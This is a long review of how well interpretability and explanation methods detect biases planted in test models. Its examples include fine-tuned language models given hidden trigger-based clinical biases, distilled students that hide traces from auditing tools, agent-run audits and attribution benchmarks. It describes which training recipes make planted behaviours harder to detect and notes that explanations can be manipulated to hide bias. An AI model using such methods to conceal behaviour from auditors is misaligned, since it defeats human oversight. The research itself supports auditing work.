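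Whichever examples they use, the researchers have to test the model on inputs that contain the trigger, such as a mention that the patient is a woman, and on matched inputs that don't. Otherwise, they could mistake a model that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in every patient for one with a gender bias.

Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, point out that when all the training examples are of one kind, most of the model's behaviour does not affect the training objective. Nothing then corrects odd changes in that behaviour. In a test, these side effects can make an explanation method look better or worse than it is.

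### Traces that make a tool look better

A bias may be easy to find only because of the way researchers planted it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 test models with four kinds of planted behaviour, such as belief in false facts about baking cakes. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five word positions, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences over all passages.

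The averages reflected the planted behaviour even though the passages were unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues translated an average difference into its 20 closest words, and at the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of those words related to the fine-tuning topic. For a model with a planted love of cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it generated text made the output resemble its fine-tuning examples. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cake model gave a method for baking a cake.

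Minder and colleagues then asked an AI agent, based on GPT-5, to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and five questions to the model, the agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them.

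These figures probably overstate how much the tool would help a practitioner find an ordinary bias. Because every fine-tuning example shared a topic, the model could reduce its error by leaning towards that topic all the time. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the change along the direction of the average difference in three models. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Training on varied conversations left little or no readable trace. A bias picked up from a small part of a large, varied dataset may not leave one either.

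Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model. A fall in the tool's success could therefore mean that the bias was better hidden or just weaker.

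### The same behaviour from seven recipes

Researchers can separate those two possibilities only by comparing models that show the planted behaviour equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small test models, built on two base models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: belief in false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. AuditBench, an earlier collection, also varied the training but did not match the strength of the behaviour across its models.

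Szablewski and colleagues trained models with six recipes, using demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Their seventh recipe resembles Adebayo and colleagues' contamination of image data. They repeated one stage of the original training of OLMo, a language model with public training data, after altering some of the examples to fit the behaviour. Within each family, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at rates within six percentage points of this "integrated" version's rate. On unrelated prompts, the models showed it 0.14% of the time on average.

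They then tried four white-box tools. Activation oracles, described earlier, answer questions about activations. Steering adds the activation difference to the model's activations as it writes, as in Minder and colleagues' study. The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into likely next words. The Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for how later layers transform those activations.

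The tools' success varied widely between recipes, and no ranking of the recipes held across behaviours, tools and base models. The integrated models were usually among the hardest for the activation oracles and for steering. When only the source of the training data changed, models that learned the submarine habit from synthetic examples were harder to read than those that learned it from existing ones. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake facts, which the tools generally read poorly.

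Distillation, in which a fresh model of a different make (the student) learns from a test model's answers (the teacher's), produced the largest drop. The activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original test models but 16.3% on the students, even though the students showed the behaviour about as often. For students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs, the rate was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning data had an unnatural style that left traces in the teachers. The students would not inherit these traces because they learned from the teachers' ordinary answers.

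Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially reduced the oracles' success in two, substantially increased it in two and made little difference in four. This weakens the case for mixing as a general solution, although the study used smaller models than many of those Minder and colleagues examined.

If a tool finds the preference for Italian food in one test model, that is only weak evidence that the tool works, because it might have failed on a model that was built differently but recommended Italian food just as often.

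### Damage that makes a tool look worse

Fine-tuning can also leave a model less coherent or less capable. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another language model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. They measured the spread of answers by its entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in position k. The effective number of positions, e^H, is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

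Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 effective positions. Fine-tuned test models did worse, and in the worst case fine-tuning raised the effective number of positions to about 2.3 times its earlier value. When Graham and colleagues asked a model that had learned to write insecure code who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. This model lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, and one trained to exploit scoring rules lost 20.

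Few of these models had biases of the kind a lender or hospital would worry about, but the same problem applies to models that do. If a model gives contradictory answers to the same question, an accurate explanation of one answer may look wrong when the tester compares it with the next answer. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, likewise calls for more natural test models.

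There is some evidence that damage to a model affects what tools can read from it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' test models and found that the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1). With so few models, this could partly reflect some other difference between the recipes.

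Damage can also make a white-box tool look better by weakening the baseline it is compared with. Wang and colleagues give an example from Pando, another collection of test models, where a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gives no reasons when asked to explain its answers. An auditor who relies on conversation learns almost nothing from such a model, so any tool that reads activations will seem to help a lot.

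### Clinical models with planted biases

Wang and colleagues argue that a test model should resemble its base model in everything but the planted behaviour, and they built a set of medical test models to meet that standard. They planted one of three biases in each copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives their requirements for how often a model picks the biased answer on multiple-choice questions, with and without the trigger.

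| Planted bias | Base model, with / without trigger | Required, with / without trigger | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: diagnose rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% / 2.4% | at least 75% / at most 5% | 59 of 162 |
| Young patient: treat aggressively | 29.6% / 22.8% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patient: give a low dose | 25.6% / 24.4% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 61 of 162 |

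The rates without the trigger are not zero because aggressive treatment or a low dose is sometimes correct. For each bias, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,500 training cases with the trigger and 500 without it. The biased answer was medically correct in half of the cases with the trigger. If it had always been correct, the model could have learned to answer well without using the patient's age, sex or race, and training on biased answers that were always wrong would have reduced its medical accuracy too much.

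Wang and colleagues trained the models to give only the letter of an answer, then asked for step-by-step reasoning at test time. This gives the auditor a more realistic black-box baseline, because the training did not directly shape whether the reasoning mentions the patient's race.

They compared each successful model with the base model on five checks: general knowledge, accuracy on other medical questions, quality of conversation, naturalness of reasoning and naturalness of activations. For the reasoning check, another language model acted as a judge and tried to tell which of the two wrote a solution to a mathematics problem. If that judge is right with probability d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. Guessing (d = 0.5) gives a score of 1, and 60% accuracy gives 0.8. The activation check used Minder and colleagues' method to look for readable traces.

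DPO did less damage to the model than training directly on the biased answers. With the age bias, for example, the DPO models kept 88% of the base model's accuracy on other medical questions, compared with 74% for direct training. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but adding a similar penalty to direct training did not close the gap. DPO also required an extra term to raise the absolute probability of the preferred answer. Without it, the age-biased models chose aggressive treatment for only 17% of young patients on average, and 43% of responses contained no usable answer.

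Adding general conversations to the training data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models picked up the style of the added data. With one source, 11.1% of their solutions contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding conversations by default. Their clinical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so the extra data had little to fix. But Graham and colleagues found that adding innocuous data restored coherence in models with a political slant on economics, though they ran only a few trials. Whether mixing helps seems to depend on the original fault and the added data, so testers should measure both the fault and the side effects.

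### Merging back toward the base model

Wang and colleagues treat the construction of a test model as a constrained problem, in which the goal is to make the planted behaviour as strong as possible while keeping every check above a minimum. The base model passes all the checks but lacks the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model has the behaviour but may fail some checks. They therefore average the two sets of weights:

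W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ and W₁ are the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The formula equals W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀), so merging keeps a fraction q of every change that fine-tuning made.

In one age-biased model, keeping 80% of the change left the bias as strong as before. At 60% or less, the bias fell below the required rate. As this percentage fell, accuracy on other medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

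On average, merging improved only slightly on DPO alone. The mean of the five checks rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Merging also weakened many of the biases too much, and only 58 of 315 merged candidates passed, compared with 34 of 72 for DPO alone. It still takes little compute, since it needs no further training.

### Auditing the clinical models

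Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit all 163 successful models. For each model, the agent began with ten answers, three of which involved the planted trigger, and could then write its own clinical cases to test its hypotheses. The ten answers came from groups with similar accuracy, so that the agent could not find the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. Another language model graded the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

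The agent had either the model's answers and reasoning alone, or those plus one of three white-box tools: the Jacobian lens, sparse autoencoder features, or "honesty steering", which pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honest statements.

All three tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the average grade for the age bias by 0.21 points. In one race-biased model, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller" for a question about an Asian man's dose. With this tool, the agent identified underdosing, and its grade rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In an age-biased model, honesty steering made the model mention lithium, a drug not mentioned in the question. The agent pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age, and its grade fell from 3.11 to 1.

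The race bias was also the easiest to find without any tools. When these models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, compared with 44% for the gender bias and 9% for age. The tools thus helped most reliably with the bias that appeared most often in the written reasoning, but explanations are most useful to practitioners when that reasoning omits the bias. Three biases are too few to establish a rule. Without tools, the agent also used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 available turns, so a more persistent auditor might get different results.

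Wang and colleagues conclude that a test model's scores on the five checks predict how much an audit will reveal. Their clinical results support this only weakly. Race-biased models with better medical accuracy produced more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (rank correlation 0.49), but gender-biased models that were better at conversation produced fewer (−0.40). Of the 60 correlations between the checks and the agent's grades, only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results do not show that normal models are consistently easier or harder to audit, but an abnormal model is still a poor stand-in for the models hospitals would use.

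Since all 163 models carried a planted bias, the audit also could not measure how often the agent would accuse an unbiased model.

### A checklist for test models

A developer who wants to know whether an explanation method finds biases should look for, or build, a set of test models with the following:

- Several signals, some visible and some not. A method that finds a hospital tag may miss a blurred background. The set should also include biases that shift only some decisions, as well as ones that control nearly all of them.
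- Several training recipes for the same bias, matched for strength. For language models, these should include a distilled student and, where the original training data are available, a model that learned the bias during its main training.
- A clean twin for each biased model. For a language model, the best twin has gone through the same fine-tuning with the link between trigger and answer removed. The original base model is not enough, because a tool could tell the two apart by detecting the fine-tuning and not the bias.
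- Evidence that each model is otherwise normal. The developer should compare its knowledge, accuracy on the task, conversation and consistency with the base model's, look for readable traces on unrelated text, and publish the results beside the explanation method's score.

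## Scoring explanations against a known bias

A tester can give a biased model and its clean counterpart the same images, with and without the planted signal, and compare explanations across all four combinations of model and image. Adebayo and colleagues defined three scores for this comparison. Let E(f, x) be the explanation of model f's output for image x, and let S measure how similar two explanations are.

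- Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) is S(E(biased model, image with signal), correct explanation). The correct explanation highlights the signal and nothing else, so a high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) is S(E(biased model, image without signal), E(clean model, image without signal)). It represents a practitioner who does not know about the signal and has no images that contain it. A high score is bad, because the biased model's explanations look normal.
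- The false alarm measure (FAM) is S(E(clean model, image with signal), E(biased model, image with signal)). A high score is bad here too, because the clean model's explanations look like those of a biased one.

For attribution maps, S is the structural similarity index. It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise score below 0.001.

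### Results for the bone-age models

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods that all use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The simplest method maps the size of the gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a black image to the real image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient backwards through the network.

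The table gives the scores for models that classify hand X-rays by bone age. FAM-GT, a variant of FAM, compares the clean model's map with the correct map for the biased model.

| Signal and score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
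| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods did reasonably well at highlighting a tag in the image when the model relied on it, but they all failed on the blurred background, where even the best map bore little resemblance to the correct one.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods can confirm a visible signal that a practitioner already suspects, but cannot reveal an unknown one. The CCM scores support this less strongly than they may appear to. For three of the four methods, CCM was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the biased and clean models' maps of the same untagged X-ray differed considerably. Only Guided Backpropagation made the biased model look normal.

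The difference might not warn anyone of the bias. An engineer rarely has a clean model for comparison, and an odd map of an untagged X-ray gives her no reason to think of a tag. The difference may not even come from the bias, since two networks that start training from different random weights can produce different maps. To rule this out, a tester would need to compute the same score for pairs of clean models. The blur results give some reason to doubt that the bias causes the difference, because CCM was lower for the blur than for the tag, even though the methods could not highlight the blur in images that had it.

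Adebayo and colleagues also found that FAM was usually higher than CCM, and inferred that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to alert a practitioner to a real fault. But two maps of a tagged image share a conspicuous object, which could make them more alike whatever the models do. Comparing K-SSD with FAM-GT is fairer because both measure resemblance to a map of the tag alone. The gradient method scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag (K-SSD) and 0.56 when it did not (FAM-GT). In a dog breed task, however, its maps scored higher for the clean model (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71), so false alarms remain a concern under this comparison too.

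The two other kinds of explanation in the study had different weaknesses. TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier, detected the tag and a striped pattern when the researchers tested for them explicitly, and it did not falsely flag the clean model. It did not detect the blur. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the biased and clean models. Automatic concept search helped little because the software that cuts images into candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of examples.

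Training-example ranking worked when the tester chose a tagged image to explain, because more of the top-ranked training images then had tags too. But more of them also belonged to the same class as the chosen image, which a practitioner might take as a sign of a healthy model.

### Differences that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about an unknown bias even if people don't notice it. To measure this information, they replaced the person with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a biased model.

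For each signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models with different starting weights. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the score was its accuracy on explanations of the other 60 models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This score has the same meaning for every kind of explanation, unlike the structural similarity of two maps. The table shows the results for two sets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

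| Planted signal | Integrated Gradients (dSprites / 3dshapes) | Training-example ranking (dSprites / 3dshapes) | Concept extraction (dSprites / 3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with attribution maps for images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would tell a person the model was biased. The classifier was not trained on the test models, so ordinary variation between training runs cannot explain its success.

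They also checked the scores on two sets of artificial explanations they had made, one of ideal attribution maps and one of pure noise. CCM was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The classifier scored 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise.

This is good evidence that the maps differ because of how the models were trained, but it does not give practitioners a way to find unknown biases. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as biased or clean, and all the biased ones carried the same signal. Anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The classifier also does not name the attribute, so the practitioner would not know what to repair.

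### Earlier benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues scored explanations of the 70 bird classifiers that had to rely on a planted signal. They measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell in the region where the signal could appear. This share should be close to 100%. SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, scored best of the five methods. On average, it put 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a random map would put there.

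SHAP's performance depended heavily on the signal. It gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, although practitioners need the most help with the faint ones. Attribution methods were also often better at showing when a model relied on a watermark's presence than when it relied on a watermark's absence. When Zhou and colleagues followed the models through training, only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution as the models came to rely on the signal.

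The tests on text included attention weights, which some researchers treat as explanations. These weights determine how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of a passage. In the beer reviews where only the articles predicted the label, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In one version with decoys, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys 12.6%. Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone were much better at picking out the articles, but they also selected some decoys.

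Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) evaluated SHAP more favourably in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and added a false signal (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. They mainly scored each method by the share of the signal's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. SHAP was the best of five methods that explain an already trained model. It did extremely well with the tag but less well with the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its decisions on the attribution maps it produces, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the signal.

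The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Zhou and colleagues required nearly all the attribution to fall on the signal, while Sun and colleagues required only that the signal be among the most highlighted parts and did not penalise highlights elsewhere. The second standard is more relevant if the practitioner only needs to notice a tag. However, Sun and colleagues scored only images where adding the signal changed the decision, which are the clearest cases of reliance. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of how well SHAP would expose a signal that shifts outputs without reversing decisions.

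*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of gender classification in text. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from the plots of well-known books and wrote male and female versions that differed only in gendered words, such as "she touches the heart of her aunt" and "he touches the heart of his uncle". They trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell the two apart, and measured how much of each explanation's total importance fell on the gendered words. Integrated Gradients, LIME and one variant of SHAP did best, but many methods were close to random when only the words for the sentence's subject had changed. On BERT, none of the eight methods matched a simple baseline that ignored the model and calculated how strongly each word varied with the label.

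This benchmark scores explanations against the words associated with the label, rather than the words the model uses. BERT had absorbed gender stereotypes from its original training data, so if one of the models treated "heart" as a female word, a faithful explanation would highlight "heart" and score lower for it. The result shows that a quick look at the data can be a better way to find associations in the data than explanation methods, but it does not show how well those methods find what a model relies on.

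### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has strengthened the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. They then added the watermark to test photographs and measured its share of the attribution under five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP.

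All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model. Whether the photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution to the watermark area, while the model's training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the model.

The biased models did rely on the watermark. Their performance score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Some highlights in the other models were also accurate, because watermarks slightly affected the outputs of models trained without them. Those models scored 0.90 on ordinary photographs and 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark. The clearest false alarms came from the models trained with watermarks on half of each class, whose scores stayed at about 0.89 however the watermarks were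 arranged. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the attributions. A method that separated evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat" might distinguish the models better.

These findings cast doubt on demonstrations in which researchers see an explanation highlight a suspicious object and conclude that the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues single out a well-known example in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The same method highlighted watermarks in their own models regardless of how the models were trained.

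One response is to compare maps across models instead of reading them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each model over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the models' rankings. An object that every model's maps highlight would then not be evidence that one particular model is biased. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and checks whether attribution to real concepts falls as the models rely more on the block.

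Two other recent detectors produced few false alarms. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for sounds recurring in the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five spurious signals, and the models learned to rely on four. The system clearly identified three of these. The fourth was wind, which the system reported as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms about models that had not learned a shortcut.

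*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) covers classifiers that receive both an image and a text. Its method measures how much of each prediction comes from each input and flags predictions with an unusual balance. Adding a marker to images of handwritten digits raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At a strict threshold, the method flagged every prediction that followed an image marker and 73.8% of those that followed a planted line of text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised detection of the planted text to 81.0%, with false alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets.

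These results are better than those from older attribution benchmarks, but the test pools contained only 10 to 15 inputs per group before filtering, too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Because the method compares each prediction with the model's usual behaviour, it would also miss a signal that the model relied on in most of its predictions. Finding that the text drove a prediction is not specific enough to guide a repair unless a further step locates the planted line.

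### Why attribution can fail in principle

Some failures would remain even if the software calculated every attribution perfectly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

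Suppose a practitioner uses such attributions to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the model does respond, and specificity the guaranteed rate when it does not. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the explanation and says "it responds" at random 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than this random guessing.

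An invented example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the darkness of a watermark on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's output. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the darkness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The attribution is 1, but a slightly lighter watermark would not change the output. Model B's output also rises to 1 at a darkness of 0.5, but then falls back to 0. The attribution is 0, but a slightly lighter watermark would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution value.

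The theorem concerns changes that do not reach the baseline. Removing the watermark would lower Model A's output by 1, so the model does rely on it in that sense, and the watermark's attribution is exactly 1. The theorem does not apply if the baseline is the same image without the watermark and the practitioner wants to know the effect of removing it. In practice, the baseline usually differs from the image in many other ways.

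The guarantee is also demanding, because it must hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests may understate what a person could learn from a map, because they evaluated the methods on single pixels, whereas a practitioner would look for a highlighted region.

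An alternative is to query the model directly. If the model's output changes by at most L times the change in a feature, then n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and they never produce a false positive. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Varying ten watermark pixels together takes roughly 20,000 queries for similar certainty, and the practitioner still has to know which pixels to vary.

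Suppressor variables, such as age in the blood pressure example, cause a different problem because a model can need them even though they are unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose the brightness of a patch of lung in an X-ray is x₁ = z + d, where z is the sign of disease that the model should predict and d is the exposure of the image. A blank corner has brightness x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly, but it needs the corner to do so, although the corner's brightness is unrelated to disease.

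If z = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. With a black image as the baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign +4 to the patch and −3 to the corner, so the corner receives 3/7, or 43%, of the total absolute attribution. These attributions are faithful to the model, since changing the corner alone would change the output. But an engineer who sees a highlighted corner may conclude that the model treats exposure as a sign of disease, even though higher exposure in real X-rays brightens the patch and the corner equally and leaves the output unchanged.

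A feature that only partly cancels the noise can still get a large weight. In an example that Haufe and colleagues analyse, x₁ contains the target plus noise, and x₂ contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in x₁. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times that of x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂. If the noise is equally strong in both and c is 0.8, the weight on x₂ is 80% as large as the weight on x₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows which common attribution methods give importance to x₂ in a case like this.

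Haufe and colleagues favour methods that relate each feature to the target separately, which would correctly give x₂ no importance as a predictor. But these methods would not show a practitioner that the model responds to x₂. She can learn both by testing whether the model relies on a highlighted feature, then checking whether that feature alone predicts the label in the data. If the model relies on the feature but the feature alone does not predict the label, it is probably a suppressor.

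Correlated features also make rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning without ties. For example, one training run may produce a credit model that relies more on income, while another run on the same data produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it cannot be stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

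An explanation of one particular model can still be correct, because the two credit models differ. The reversals matter when a lender retrains regularly and presents one explanation as an account of the whole system. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduces the reversals to below 1%, but the average describes the training procedure and may not describe the model the lender uses.

### The weight of a highlighted tag

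A highlighted tag is stronger evidence of bias when the same method rarely highlights tags in models that ignore them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 10% rely on a tag, and the method flags a model by highlighting that tag. If it flags 80% of the biased models and 50% of the clean ones, it produces 80 correct flags and 450 false ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that a model is biased from 10% to only 80/530, or about 15%. If the method doesn't flag a model, the probability falls to 20/470, or about 4%.

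Reducing false alarms would help far more than detecting the remaining biased models. If the method flagged every biased model and half the clean ones, a flagged model would have an 18% chance of being biased. If it flagged 80% of the biased models but only 5% of the clean ones, the chance would be 64%. If it highlighted the tag equally often in both kinds of model, as Clark and colleagues' results suggest some methods nearly do, a flag would leave the probability at 10%. These calculations also assume that nobody has interfered with the explanations, which developers can manipulate to hide a bias.

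A weak flag can still be useful if it is easy to check. When a map highlights a tag, the engineer can erase the tag and see whether the output changes. In the original example, checking all 530 flagged models this way would find 80 biased ones but involve 450 unnecessary tests. It would also miss the 20 biased models that the method did not flag.

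## Testing whether people find the bias

An explanation can highlight the hospital tag that a model relies on, but the engineer may still overlook the tag or decide that it doesn't matter. Researchers can only learn how often this happens by studying people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier review that found that only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve human subjects. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with human subjects, from nine major conferences. They list 31 that measured trust, but only 15 that tested whether people could detect undesired behaviour, such as a model's use of an attribute it should ignore. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for testing detection, because a convincing explanation can increase people's trust in a biased model.

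### Choices in the design of a study

A study's result depends heavily on its task, and researchers have mainly used four:

- Name the attributes. People look at explanations and decide which attributes the model uses. Researchers can mark the answers against the model's measured reliance, but if they supply a list of attributes, they give a hint that a practitioner would not have.
- Choose between models. People compare explanations of two models and pick the one they expect to work better in practice. This is easy if one of the models is absurd.
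- Recommend deployment. People decide whether a model is ready for use. This is closest to a practitioner's real decision, but it also depends on which faults a person will accept. Sixt and colleagues decided against it after people in their pilot studies approved a model they knew was biased.
- Predict outputs. People guess what the model will output for a given input. Someone who understands the model should do well, but if the model is usually right, so will someone who simply works out the right answer.

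Practitioners are scarce and expensive, so researchers often recruit online workers, who may know nothing about the subject or about machine learning. The abstract animals of Two4Two solve part of this problem, because anyone can learn to recognise them in a few minutes.

A study also needs a baseline group that sees only inputs and outputs. It needs some questions to which the right answer is "no bias", because otherwise a person who suspected everything would get a perfect score. Researchers must decide whether to warn people about the bias. If they mention hospital tags beforehand, they learn only whether people can confirm a suspicion.

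### Faulty ages in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested data scientists on the kinds of problem they meet at work. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, identified six common problems, and built these into a task in which a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one problem, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate carelessly filled-in missing values. The model's predictions of high income then spiked at age 38.

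Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each attribute, so users can read the effect of age directly from a chart.

Four of the 11 people noticed the problem with the ages. Three noticed that the data included education twice in different forms, which splits its importance between two attributes and makes each look minor. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" meant the same thing. People did better on problems they could recognise from general experience. For example, ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. On average, people found fewer than three of the six problems.

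These counts are generous, because the researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income and gave credit for any answer that showed confusion or suspicion. The sample is also very small, so four successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Every participant used a tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools helped.

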